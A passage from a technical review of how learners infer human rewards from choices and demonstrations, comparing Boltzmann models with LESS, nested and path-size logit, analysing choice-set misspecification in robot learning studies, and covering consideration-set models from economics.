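s(ξ, ξ′) = [1 / (σ√(2π))] × exp(−‖Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′)‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel s is largest when two trajectories have the same features and falls towards zero as their features move apart. Its integral estimates how crowded the feature space is around ξ. The bandwidth σ sets how close two trajectories have to be to count as similar. In a finite sample where all the feature vectors differ, LESS gives the same probabilities as the Boltzmann model when σ is very small, because each trajectory is similar only to itself, and when σ is very large, because all trajectories are equally similar.

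Bobu and colleagues choose the σ that makes a sample of trajectories most probable under the density estimate. As printed, their formula has no maximum, because it includes each trajectory in its own density estimate, and that trajectory's contribution grows without limit as σ shrinks. The standard fix is to leave each trajectory out of its own estimate.

Dividing by the density makes the reference measure roughly uniform over features instead of over trajectories. The result no longer depends much on how the modeller parametrises the trajectories, but it does depend on how they define the features. In the driving example, LESS roughly reproduces the speed model if the feature is speed and the duration model if the feature is duration.

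### Tests on human choices

To compare the two models, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Each participant chose a path across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw a left path and a right path of equal length, plus a bad path through the obstacle as the attention check. In this group, 47.5% chose the left path. The other group, of 37 people, saw two more right paths with the same length and number of turns.

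| | Share choosing the left path |
|---|---|
| Two good paths, observed | 47.5% |
| Four good paths, Boltzmann prediction | 23% |
| Four good paths, LESS prediction | 47.5% |
| Four good paths, observed | 41% |

The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). It fell between the two predictions and would match a model in which the three right paths count as about 1.3 separate options. Neither model predicted that people would prefer one of the right paths to the other two.

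This evidence is weaker than it appears from the p-values. Both predictions start from the 47.5% in the first group, which is an estimate from 40 people. When sampling error in both groups is included, the result is about 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction (p ≈ 0.08). Bobu and colleagues also set the densities by hand, at one for the left path and three for each right path, so the study did not test the kernel.

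The result could also arise if about half the participants always prefer to go left and the others always prefer to go right. Adding paths on the right would then not change anyone's side, even if each person followed a Boltzmann model with a high β. Economists call a model that averages over such differences a mixed logit, and it violates IIA for the group although each member satisfies it. Each participant made only one choice, so the study cannot distinguish this explanation from LESS. If the mixed logit is correct, a robot that learns a separate reward for each person would need no correction.

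In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues tested a model in which people estimate rewards with some noise and also compare the options attribute by attribute. They fitted the models separately to each person in a dataset with hundreds of choices per person. The best version of their model had a prediction error (negative log-likelihood) of 99,147, compared with 103,669 for the Boltzmann model. This suggests that the other available options affect individuals' choices, and that differences between people don't explain everything. Their models also did better on hotel choices that an earlier study had designed to produce three such effects, including similarity (536 against 573).

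These participants chose among options on a screen, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people choose among the countless alternatives to a demonstration. The gains also come partly from effects other than similarity. In another dataset, people compared pairs of voting districts. The rewards that De Peuter and colleagues inferred had a rank correlation of 0.62 with separately collected rankings, compared with 0.16 for rewards inferred with the Boltzmann model. But people saw only two options at a time, so no third option could be a duplicate, and something else must explain the improvement.

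### Learning too little or too much

Similar alternatives also affect how strongly a learner responds to a demonstration. Suppose there is one path on the left of an obstacle and nine similar paths on the right. The learner gives equal prior probability to two hypotheses: the person likes the left, so the left path has reward 1 and the others 0, or the person likes the right, so the rewards are reversed. With β = 1, the posterior probability that the person likes the side they chose is:

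| Demonstration | Boltzmann | LESS, right paths as exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| A right path | 56% | 73% |
| The left path | 86% | 73% |

For the right path, the Boltzmann likelihoods are e / (9e + 1) = 0.107 and 1 / (e + 9) = 0.085, which hardly differ. Someone choosing at random would probably go right anyway, so going right is weak evidence of a preference. Bobu and colleagues call this under-learning, and call the strong conclusion from the left path over-learning. Both updates are correct if the person chooses at random among ten separate paths, but mistaken if the person first chooses a side.

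Bobu and colleagues used a simulation to test what happens when the learner has the wrong model. They generated demonstrations on a grid with two objects, using either Boltzmann or LESS to simulate the person, and then inferred the reward with each model. Eight reward functions and 150 random seeds gave 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each simulated person. On average, the true reward received a higher posterior probability when the learner used the model that had generated the demonstrations. LESS was therefore better only for people who behave as LESS predicts. It kept its advantage when the simulated person judged similarity partly by a path's average position and the learner didn't know this. But if such a hidden feature made every path look distinct to the person, their choices would approach those predicted by the Boltzmann model.

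In one set of simulated demonstrations, most of the paths were in a sparse part of the feature space and stayed away from both objects, while two were in a denser part and passed close to one of the objects. The Boltzmann learner gave these two little weight and confidently inferred that the person wanted to avoid both objects, which was correct. LESS gave them more weight and was uncertain whether the person wanted to avoid both objects or only one. Bobu and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann learner would have been confidently wrong if the two misleading paths had been the ones in the sparse region.

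Bobu and colleagues then tried both models on a real robot arm with seven joints. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a coffee mug, keeping it close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. The full integral was too hard to compute, so the learner used a sample of 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 trajectories as the choice set. (Importance weights can correct for how a learner draws such a sample, but they recover the original sum with all its near-duplicates.) For each sample size, they drew ten different sets and measured how much the ten posteriors differed.

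When the learner used one demonstration at a time, LESS gave more consistent posteriors than the Boltzmann model in the laptop task for samples of 10, 30 and 100 trajectories. There was no significant difference at 300 or 1,000. The table task showed a similar pattern, but in the task about the person's own body the models differed significantly only at 1,000. When the learner combined all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated the Boltzmann posterior, whichever trajectories were in the sample.

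This experiment measured consistency, not accuracy, because nobody knew the participants' true reward functions. A learner that always gives too much weight to the same few demonstrations would score well. The results therefore don't show that the Boltzmann model infers more accurate rewards from a batch of demonstrations, or that LESS does from a single one.

### Nested and path-size logit

Economists had developed their own corrections long before LESS. Nested logit divides the options into groups, or nests. The person chooses a nest and then an option within it:

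P(a | Nₖ) = exp(βₖ r(a)) / Σ exp(βₖ r(a′)), summed over the options a′ in nest Nₖ

P(Nₖ) ∝ exp(μVₖ), where Vₖ = (1/βₖ) log Σ exp(βₖ r(a′))

Here βₖ is the inverse temperature within the nest, and μ is the inverse temperature for choices between nests. IIA still holds within each nest. The ratio μ/βₖ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower ratio means the options in the nest are closer substitutes. For the commuter, with 2a and 2b in one nest, the probability of path 1 is 1 / (1 + 2^(μ/βₖ)). This is one third when the ratio is 1, as in the Boltzmann model, and approaches one half as the ratio goes to 0. For Pitis's 11 responses, with the other 10 in one nest, the distinct response has probability 1 / (1 + 10^(μ/βₖ)), which is 24% at a ratio of 0.5 and 44% at 0.1.

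A learner can estimate the ratio from choices, but the modeller has to define the nests. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire knew of no method for finding the best nesting structure directly from data. Nests also don't suit a road network, where a route may share its first half with one route and its second half with another. Cross-nested logit lets an option belong partly to several nests, but *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025) notes that such extensions become more complex as the network grows.

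Path-size logit instead adds a correction to each path's reward:

P(i) ∝ exp(β[r(i) + log Sᵢ])

Sᵢ = Σ (lₐ / Lᵢ) × 1 / Σ (L* / Lⱼ)

The outer sum is over the links a in path i, and the inner sum is over the paths j in C that use link a. lₐ is the length of link a, Lᵢ and Lⱼ are the lengths of paths i and j, and L* is the length of the shortest path in C. If all the paths are equally long, each link's share of the path's length is divided by the number of paths that use that link. A path that shares no links then has size 1, and two identical paths have size ½ each.

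For paths 2a and 2b, each with total length T and a separate stretch of length δ, the size S is (T + δ) / 2T. If the separate stretch is half of the trip, S = 0.75, and with β = 1 the three probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%. They approach 50%, 25% and 25% as δ goes to 0. Unlike the action-level model, which can also give 50%, 25% and 25%, path-size logit accounts for the length of the shared road and gives the same probabilities in both directions.

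These models use different information to decide which options are similar:

| Model | What the modeller supplies | Options count as similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Nested logit | A division of the options into groups | They are in the same group |
| Path-size logit | A list of paths and the links in each | They share links |
| LESS | Features and a bandwidth | Their features are close |
| Attribute rule | Attributes, or enough choices to infer them | They share attributes |

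Path-size logit and LESS can disagree about which paths are duplicates. If two roads on opposite banks of a river have the same travel time and toll, path-size logit treats them as separate because they share no links, but LESS treats them as duplicates if time and toll are its only features. In the grid study, the left and right paths were equally long, so with length as its only feature, LESS would have treated all four good paths as duplicates and given each the same probability, as the Boltzmann model does when rewards are equal. To distinguish left from right, LESS needs a feature for the side of the obstacle, even if the person doesn't care which side the path is on.

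A modeller could instead ask people which trajectories seem similar. But *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) points out that common models of similarity judgements also assume IIA.

Path-size logit also requires a list of paths, which soft Q-values do not need. Nested recursive logit combines the two ideas by letting the amount of randomness vary between junctions or roads in the soft Bellman equation. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice models, warns that choices can be correlated for several reasons. For example, routes may share roads, or a traveller may have the same unobserved tastes on every trip. A neural network can predict routes well without distinguishing these causes, but the causes have different consequences when a road closes.

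### Reasons to keep IIA

A practical advantage of IIA is that a designer can add or remove options without recalibrating the preferences among the rest. When a third route opens, the relative probabilities of the first two stay the same under a Boltzmann model, but change under path-size logit if the new route shares a link with only one of them. Pitis suggests checking whether the log odds between two actions change when others become available.

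Pitis also derives the Boltzmann model from a set of axioms. One axiom requires the ratio of two actions' probabilities to be a function ψ of the difference between their Q-values. For any three actions a, b and c, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c equals the ratio of a to c, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the Q-value differences for the first two ratios. If better actions must also be more likely, ψ has to be an exponential, which gives a softmax. With only two actions, this constraint doesn't apply, and other functions also work.

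Another axiom applies IIA to value by requiring an action's probability to depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action became unavailable. Together with the assumption that improving an option never makes the whole set worse, this axiom leads to the log-sum-exp and the soft Bellman equation. Pitis acknowledges that the axiom is a strong assumption. The axioms describe how an artificial agent should choose, so they don't show that human demonstrators choose this way. Pitis also advises against using the Boltzmann model when actions are similar or correlated.

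The axioms apply IIA separately in each state. Pitis leaves open whether this implies IIA for whole trajectories, meaning that the odds between two trajectories never depend on which others are available. With soft Q-values, trajectory-level IIA holds in a deterministic environment without discounting, because they reproduce the trajectory-level model. With discounting, it fails in the three-path network. If γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and paths 1 and 2 are equally good after they split, closing path 2 raises the odds of path 1 against path 3 by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 7%. With Q* in place of soft Q-values, closing path 2 doubles these odds, although the choice at each junction still satisfies IIA.

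## What happens when the assumed choice set is wrong

Similar options can distort a Boltzmann model even when the person could have chosen any of them. A different problem arises when the learner's choice set includes options the person couldn't take or didn't notice, or leaves out options the person rejected. In a 2017 post on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans warned that an observer who wrongly believes an agent can take some action may infer that the agent highly values not taking it.

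Suppose a commuter drives to work every day because no bus stops near their home. A learner that assumes there is a bus will infer that the commuter dislikes buses. Its predictions will be correct every day, so no one will see the mistake in the data until the city adds a bus stop. Steinhardt and Evans point out more generally that a learner can predict actions well and still be wrong about the values behind them.

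Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) were the first to classify errors in the assumed choice set, in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. One has flashy packaging, and the other is plain, cheaper and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that they like flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

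For example, suppose the robot initially thinks the shopper is equally likely to want value or to like flashy packaging. The plain pack's reward is 1 higher than the flashy pack's under the first hypothesis and 1 lower under the second. With β = 1, a shopper who can choose either pack buys the flashy one 27% of the time under the first hypothesis and 73% under the second. If the robot sees the shopper buy the flashy pack and wrongly assumes both were available, its belief that the shopper wants value falls from 50% to 27%. With the correct choice set, which contains only the flashy pack, the belief would stay at 50%, because a shopper with one option buys it under either hypothesis.

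The effect of adding an option a to a choice set C has a simple form. The partition function grows from Z to Z + exp(β r(a)), which multiplies the likelihood of the observed choice by

Z / (Z + exp(β r(a))) = 1 − P(a | θ, C ∪ {a})

Adding an option to the assumed choice set multiplies the likelihood of a demonstration under each reward θ by the probability that a person with that reward would have passed up the new option. This shifts belief away from rewards under which the person would probably have taken it. The shift is unjustified if the person couldn't have taken the option.

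Enlarging the assumed choice set can make a learner less confident in a conclusion at first and then confident of the opposite. In the coffee example, the belief that the person "wants no spill" falls from 73% to 50% to 12% as the set grows. Adding the 50% spill to the smallest set multiplies the likelihood of "wants no spill" by 0.33 and that of "wants spill" by 0.91, which exactly cancels the original evidence. Adding the 0% and 25% spills then multiplies these likelihoods by 0.13 and 0.96, which lowers the belief to 12%.

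### Five kinds of mismatch

Let C_H be the set the person chooses from, C_R the set the learner assumes, and c\* the option with the highest true reward across the two sets. Freedman and colleagues label a mismatch A if both sets contain c\*, and B if only C_R does. They add a 1 if C_R is a subset of C_H, a 2 if it is a superset, and a 3 if the sets only partly overlap. B1 is impossible because a subset of C_H cannot contain an option that C_H lacks.

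They leave out cases where the person chooses something outside C_R. In those cases, the robot can tell that its assumption is wrong, and they suggest it fall back on a safe default policy. Jonnavittula and Losey instead add the demonstration to the assumed set and continue learning, so the robot no longer gets this warning.

Freedman and colleagues simulated all five classes on four 20×20 grids with lava. Each trajectory starts in the upper-left corner and ends at the goal in the lower-right corner or after 35 steps. The reward has weights for lava, reaching the goal and each step spent alive. The learner's prior fixes the goal weight at 2 and is uniform over the other two weights.

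For each of the four grids, they listed the trajectories that are optimal under at least one candidate reward. They then drew C_H and C_R at random from this list, with six pairs per class on each grid, or 24 per class in total. The simulated person always demonstrated the best trajectory in C_H. The learner updated its belief once with C_H and once with C_R, and planned a trajectory from the average reward under each posterior. Regret is the true reward of the plan based on C_H minus that of the plan based on C_R, so a negative value means the wrong set led to a better plan.

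| Class | Learner's set compared with the person's | Can the person choose the best option? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Larger | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Larger | No | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong set often made no difference to the quality of the plan. The highest regret was 1.2 in A3 and 1.6 in B2, but 24.7 in B3, where that one case accounts for half of the total. B3 errors can therefore make a plan much worse, but the estimate of their mean regret is rough, with a standard error of 1.3 from 24 cases.

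### Learning the opposite of the true reward

B3 is so dangerous because the person's choice can be the worst option in C_R. This can't happen in A3, where the person demonstrates the best option. In B2, C_R includes everything the person rejected, so it normally contains something worse than their choice, except when they had only one option, like the peanut shopper. In B3, C_R can leave out all the worse options the person avoided and include only better ones they couldn't choose.

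Suppose the person in the coffee example wants no spill but can only spill 75% or 100%, and chooses 75%. If the learner assumes all five spill levels were available, it assigns a 12% probability to the person wanting no spill. If it leaves out the 100% spill, that probability falls to 5%, because 75% looks careful only when compared with 100%.

In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, a person who dislikes both lava and long trajectories has only two poor options and picks the one with slightly less lava. A learner with a B2 set correctly infers that the person dislikes lava, but wrongly infers that they like long trajectories, because the set contains shorter trajectories with the same amount of lava. In the B3 set, the demonstration is the longest trajectory and has the most lava, so the learner infers that the person likes both.

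In their fifth grid, the simulated person considers only trajectories that end at the goal. This bias is more realistic, since people may take "goal" to mean the place where the task ends. The learner's set also includes a trajectory that avoids the lava but doesn't end at the goal. The person never considers it and demonstrates a long trajectory through lava. The regret is 0.666, about three times the B2 average, although the two sets differ by only one trajectory.

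### When errors cancel out

The results for A1 and A2 are exact mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. Let R(C, c) be the true reward that the robot earns after seeing demonstration c and assuming choice set C. If the person would give the same demonstration with either of two sets, swapping the sets reverses the sign of the regret:

Regret(C_x, C_y) = R(C_x, c) − R(C_y, c) = −Regret(C_y, C_x)

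In each pair of choice sets, the first is the person's and the second is the learner's. If each pair is as likely as the same pair swapped, the expected regret is zero. By the same argument, the expected difference in entropy between the learner's two beliefs is also zero.

Both conditions hold when A1 and A2 are combined. The best option is in both sets, and a person who makes no mistakes always picks it. But the theorem does not show that either class is harmless on its own. Real errors are unlikely to be symmetric, because a designer who always assumes every feasible trajectory was available always errs in the same direction. A person who chooses noisily may also give different demonstrations with different sets.

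If the learner's prior, choice set and β are all correct, no other way of learning from the same demonstration can do better on average. A wrong choice set can therefore help on average only if it compensates for another error, or if the average covers selected cases. Both may be true here. The simulated person never makes mistakes, although the Boltzmann likelihood allows for them, and the A classes include only cases where the person can demonstrate the best option in either set. In A2, the learner wrongly assumes that the person rejected the extra options, but correctly concludes that they are worse than the demonstration. In B2, at least one of the extra options is better than the demonstration, so treating it as rejected misleads the learner.

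### The case for assuming fewer options

Jonnavittula and Losey focus on people who cannot demonstrate what they want, such as a user with a physical disability who controls a robot arm with a joystick. They compare overestimating the person's choice set (C_R contains C_H) with underestimating it (C_H contains C_R). Their first three propositions assume that the person always chooses the best trajectory available (β → ∞), that the demonstration is in C_R and that no two trajectories have the same reward. The likelihood of a demonstration is then 1 if it is the best trajectory in C_R under a given reward, and 0 otherwise.

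1. Overestimating leaves the same rewards or fewer with a likelihood of 1, so the learner is at least as confident as one that knows C_H. Underestimating has the opposite effect. Jonnavittula and Losey call these learners risk-seeking and risk-averse.
2. At worst, a learner that overestimates becomes certain of the wrong reward. C_R may contain something better than the demonstration, which rules out the true reward and leaves only a false one.
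3. At worst, a learner that underestimates learns nothing. If C_R contains only the demonstration, every reward has a likelihood of 1, and the posterior equals the prior.

Under these assumptions, underestimating the choice set never rules out the true reward. The demonstration is the best trajectory in C_H, so it is also the best in any subset of C_H that contains it.

A robot could try to avoid both errors by waiting for the person to show everything they can do. Proposition 4 explains why this takes too long, and it allows the person to choose noisily. If C_H contains n trajectories with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the probability of seeing the worst trajectory at least once in N demonstrations is at most

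1 − [(n − 2 + e^β) / (n − 1 + e^β)]^N

Suppose the person can only tilt the cup or turn it over. With β = 5, the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing the cup turned over at least once in 50 demonstrations, and would need about 450 demonstrations for a 95% chance. But the robot can recognise a tilted cup as an attempt to keep it upright only if it knows that the person could have turned it over.

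Jonnavittula and Losey therefore generate alternatives from the demonstration itself. They start with the observed trajectories and add three kinds of variation that the person could probably have produced:

- Noisy alternatives add small random deformations to the path, like the effect of pressing the joystick in slightly the wrong direction.
- Sparse alternatives stay close to the path but use fewer or smaller joystick inputs.
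- Consistent alternatives stay close to the path but change the joystick input as little as possible from one moment to the next.

To generate sparse and consistent alternatives, the robot minimises the squared distance from the demonstrated path plus λ times a penalty. The penalty is based on the total size of the inputs for sparse alternatives and on the changes between successive inputs for consistent ones. A larger λ gives simpler alternatives that are further from the demonstration. The learner computes Z over these alternatives and the demonstrations.

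*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) assumes that people's inputs are intentional improvements and trains a reward model to score their trajectories higher than nearby alternatives.

### Tests with limited demonstrators

Jonnavittula and Losey first tested their method on simulated people with different values of β and different limitations. In one environment, the person steers a point around lava but can see only a short distance. In two others, they balance a pole on a cart or land a spacecraft, but can change their input only at limited intervals. In the fourth, they guide three race cars past obstacles but can control only one at a time.

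Jonnavittula and Losey compared their method with three other learners: one that knew C_H, one that assumed every demonstration was possible, and one that used only noisy alternatives. Each learner chose among a small set of candidate rewards. The learner that assumed every demonstration was possible was overconfident compared with the one that knew C_H, while their method and the learner that used only noisy alternatives were more cautious. Their method also used imperfect demonstrations to identify what the simulated people wanted.

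They then recruited ten students to teleoperate a seven-joint robot arm with a two-axis joystick. Each task included an obstacle to demonstrating the desired behaviour:

- To drop rubbish in a bin, the arm had to rotate around an obstacle, but the joystick controlled only its position.
- To stack a marker, participants had to move precisely while the system added noise to the robot's motion.
- To carry coffee, they had to keep the cup upright, but moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup.

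Each participant gave three to five demonstrations per task. The full method inferred weights closer to the true ones and produced robot behaviour with lower regret than using noisy alternatives alone or including every trajectory in the choice set. Participants also rated the full method significantly higher (p < 0.01). The learner that assumed every trajectory was available reproduced the participants' mistakes.

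The study supports using generated alternatives when people cannot demonstrate the behavior they want. But every task imposed this limitation, so the study does not show how the method works with skilled demonstrators. Someone who deliberately tilts a cup to pour from it might produce much the same path as someone trying to keep it upright. If the learner compares that path only with clumsier ones that spill more, it will tend to treat the tilt as an accident.

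### Which error causes overconfidence

The two papers appear to contradict each other on this point. Freedman and colleagues define the entropy change as

ΔH = H(B_H) − H(B_R)

where B_H is the belief based on the person's true set and B_R is the belief based on the learner's assumed set. Lower entropy means more confidence, so a positive ΔH means that the wrong set makes the learner overconfident. They report a mean of +0.256 for A1, where the learner's set is too small, and −0.256 for A2, where it is too large. According to these figures, small sets cause overconfidence. Jonnavittula and Losey conclude the opposite from both their proof and their simulations.

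The definition is correct, but the reported signs are hard to reconcile with it. With a uniform prior, a one-option set leaves the belief uniform, with the highest possible entropy, so ΔH must be zero or negative for the smallest A1 sets. Larger sets behave similarly in the coffee example. Suppose the person wants no spill, can spill 0% or 25%, and chooses 0%. With the correct set, the belief in "wants no spill" is 73%. If the learner also includes 50%, an A2 error, the belief rises to 88%, and with all five spill levels it reaches 98%.

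The grid experiment's design should have the same effect. Every trajectory on Freedman and colleagues' list is optimal under some candidate reward. Adding a trajectory to the learner's set mainly lowers the likelihood of the rewards that favour that trajectory, which tends to concentrate belief on rewards that favour the demonstration.

The simplest explanation for the entropy results is that the subtraction was done in the opposite order, although the published figures cannot prove this. The regret results also support this explanation. Freedman and colleagues say that regret can be negative when the wrong choice set makes the robot more confident in the true reward. They find that misspecification tends to help in class A2, but A2's negative ΔH would mean that the robot was less confident. The regret table contains another error, since it gives A1 a lower quartile of 0.1664 and an upper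 quartile of 0.0.

If so, A1 and A3 tended to cause underconfidence, and A2 and B2 overconfidence, as Jonnavittula and Losey's first proposition predicts for smaller and larger sets respectively. But the proposition can fail when β is finite, because an extra option can then slightly reduce confidence. For example, if the person can spill 0% or 100% and chooses 0%, adding 25% to the assumed set lowers the belief that they want no spill from 98.2% to 97.7%.

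The proposition also requires at least one candidate reward under which the demonstration is the best option in C_R. The three-option coffee set doesn't satisfy this, because a 75% spill is never the best choice for someone who wants to spill as much or as little as possible. The learner's belief stays at 50% for every β, while the belief based on the person's true set of 75% and 100% approaches certainty as β grows. In this example, overestimating the choice set makes the learner underconfident. If the learner also considered that the person might want to spill exactly 75%, it would become confident in that hypothesis instead.

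### Whether to assume too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues recommend erring towards a large set, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend erring towards a small one. They disagree partly because they compare different errors. If a person cannot demonstrate the best trajectory, assuming they can do everything leads to B2, not A2. If the learner instead uses a true subset of what the person can do, the error is A1.

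In the grid experiment, mean regret was 0.04 in A1 and 0.228 in B2, so Freedman and colleagues' results slightly support using a small set for people with limited abilities. But the difference is only a little larger than its standard error of about 0.16. The evidence that a large set helps capable people is even weaker, since mean regret in A2 was −0.04 with a standard error of 0.10. Their advice to avoid B3 has the strongest support.

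A small set doesn't always avoid B3. If a person can spill only 75% or 100% and the learner assumes the options are 50% and 75%, the probability it assigns to "wants no spill" falls to 27%. Jonnavittula and Losey's method therefore depends on generating alternatives the person could have produced. A noisy deformation might improve on the demonstration in a way the person couldn't achieve, although for a carefully controlled task most random deformations probably make it worse.

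The guarantee for small sets also depends on the person making no mistakes. Suppose a person with β = 4 wants to spill coffee and can choose any of the five amounts. They choose 75% instead of 100% about 23% of the time. When they do, a learner that assumes only 75% and 100% were available gives "wants no spill" a probability of 73%, when the correct probability is 12%. A set that is too small can therefore leave the learner with less accurate beliefs than it started with. The grid experiment could not reveal this problem because the simulated person always chose the best trajectory in their set.

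Whether to use a large or small choice set therefore depends on what the learner knows about the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is an expert who can produce nearly every trajectory, a large set is close to correct and uses the information in the trajectories the expert rejected. If the demonstrator tries hard but has limited control, a small set of realistic alternatives is safer. If the demonstrator is both limited and erratic, the learner may become confident in the wrong reward with either set.

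### Later studies with human data

Later studies address related problems without directly comparing large and small choice sets. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, trained robots on demonstrations from 20 people, including demonstrations of air hockey. For each demonstrated action, their method defines a region of nearby actions the person might have meant, and the robot learns a simple, consistent policy within these regions. This outperformed existing methods that learn from recorded demonstrations alone, which suggests that people often mean something slightly different from what they show. But the method doesn't infer a reward, and its alternatives are actions the person may have intended rather than options the person passed up.

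It can also be unclear whether a person ignored a feature because they don't care about it or simply failed to emphasise it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses targeted explanations to help resolve this ambiguity. Its user study collected 216 robot-arm demonstrations from 12 people under three feedback conditions.

People may also fail to notice something that affects the outcome of their choice. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who leave some objects out of their plans. A driver who ignores a patch of ice may drive over it and slide into a parked car. An IRL method that assumes the driver noticed everything may be unable to reproduce this behaviour. The experiment did not test how often people make such errors.

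Explicit choice sets don't fully solve the attention problem either. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) studies people comparing pairs of options. If a person misses an important difference, their choices may split almost evenly, and a standard Boltzmann learner infers that the options are almost equally good. Xing models this by letting β vary between pairs. Suppose options A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and β is 0.1 for A against B, 0.5 for B against C and 0.05 for A against C. The person chooses the better option more than half the time in every pair, but a learner that assumes a single β and sees each pair equally often ranks B above A, because B's advantage over C is much easier to notice than A's advantage over B or C.

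On Chatbot Arena, people compare responses from pairs of language models. Xing found cyclic patterns in their votes that were too large to be sampling noise and that no single reward scale could reproduce. Varying attention could explain these patterns, but so could differences between voters or between the prompts they used.

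## Estimating which alternatives a person considered

Instead of assuming a choice set, some methods treat it as one more unknown and estimate it from behaviour. Economists and marketing researchers call the options that a person evaluated before choosing the consideration set. Their standard framework comes from Manski (1977), in *The structure of random utility models*, and splits a choice into two stages:

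P(i) = Σ P(C) P(i | C), summed over every set C that contains option i.

P(C) is the probability that the person considers exactly the options in C, and P(i | C) is the probability that they then pick i. If the second stage is a Boltzmann model, each C has its own partition function, and the probability of choosing i is the average of P(i | C) over all sets C, weighted by P(C).

A person choosing from n options may have considered any of 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, which is 1,023 for ten options and more than 10¹⁵ for fifty. Choices from one menu of ten options provide only nine independent frequencies, far too few to estimate both the probabilities of 1,023 sets and the rewards. Every practical version of the model therefore needs an assumption about how consideration sets form.

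### Unnoticed or disliked

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, assume that the person notices each option a with its own probability γ(a), independently of the others, and then picks the best option they noticed. The probability of picking a from a menu M is

P(a | M) = γ(a) × Π (1 − γ(b)), multiplied over every b in M that the person prefers to a.

The person picks option a if they notice it and miss every better option. If they notice nothing, they take a default, such as leaving the shop. The model has no β because all the randomness comes from attention.

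Choices from a single menu cannot separate the effects of attention and reward. Suppose a person picks A over B 30% of the time. If they always consider both, a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers that A's reward is 0.85 lower than B's, since log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. But if they always notice B and notice A only 30% of the time, A could be their favourite, which they pick whenever they notice it. If they instead notice A 60% of the time and pick it half of those times, the rewards are equal. Observing more choices between A and B would not distinguish these explanations, yet which item a robot should fetch for the person depends on which explanation is correct.

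Changing the menu can help show which alternatives a person considered. In this example, the person prefers A to B, notices A 30% of the time and B 90% of the time, and can also take neither. The Boltzmann model's rewards reproduce the choices in the first row.

| Menu | Model | Picks A | Picks B | Takes neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both models | 30% | 63% | 7% |
| B only | Both models | n/a | 90% | 10% |
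| A only | Attention | 30% | n/a | 70% |
| A only | Boltzmann | 81% | n/a | 19% |

The two models make different predictions about what happens when B is removed. In the attention model, A stays at 30%, because a worse option never affects the choice of a better one. In the Boltzmann model, A rises above 30%, because it gains a share of B's probability. Removing A would not distinguish the models, because both predict that B rises to 90%.

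With a third option c, the default choices reveal attention even if the learner knows nothing about the person's preferences:

γ(a) = 1 − √[P(default | {a, b}) × P(default | {a, c}) / P(default | {b, c})]

The person takes the default only when they consider none of the other alternatives, so the terms for b and c cancel and leave (1 − γ(a))² under the root.

The attention model also violates IIA. Suppose a person prefers a to c and c to b, and notices a 40% of the time, c 60% and b 80%. When only a and b are available, they pick b more often (48% against 40%). Adding c cuts b's share to 19% and leaves a's at 40%, so they now pick a more often than b. The frequencies from either menu alone would not reveal the preference.

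These inferences require γ(a) to stay the same across menus. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if attention can vary freely with the menu, the model can fit any choice data. Changing the menu is also harder with demonstrations, because closing a road or moving an obstacle usually removes many trajectories at once, and the person has to demonstrate the task both before and after.

### Asymmetric responses to prices

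Changes in the options' attributes can serve the same purpose as changes in the menu. In a Boltzmann model, raising the reward of option k changes the probability of option j at the rate

∂P(j)/∂r(k) = −β P(j) P(k)

Swapping j and k gives the same value, so if a dollar matters equally for every product, the effect of k's price on demand for j equals the effect of j's price on demand for k. *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) uses the fact that this symmetry breaks down when prices also affect what people notice.

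For example, suppose 20% of an insurer's customers compare plans each year and the rest keep their current plan. If rival plans become $100 cheaper, half of those who compare switch, or 10% of all customers. If the current plan becomes $100 more expensive instead, the price difference is the same, but the increase might prompt 40% of customers to compare plans, and half of them, or 20% of all customers, would switch. If all customers compared plans every year, both changes would have the same effect.

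Let μ be the probability that a customer compares plans, p₀ the price of their current plan, and s(j) the share of customers who choose plan j. If μ depends only on p₀, then

∂s(j)/∂p₀ − ∂s(0)/∂pⱼ = s(j) × ∂log μ/∂p₀

where plan 0 is the current plan. The researcher can measure everything except the last factor, so the asymmetry reveals how attention responds to price. Finding the level of attention takes another assumption, for example that everyone compares plans once the price is extreme enough, or that μ follows a logistic curve.

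In a second version of the model, each product has its own probability of being considered, which depends on its price. To test this version, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl had 149 Yale students make 7,450 choices among products from the university bookstore. Each screen showed a random subset of ten products at random prices, and a product was more likely to appear when its price was higher. The researchers then tried to recover the students' preferences and the probabilities of appearing without using the record of what each screen showed.

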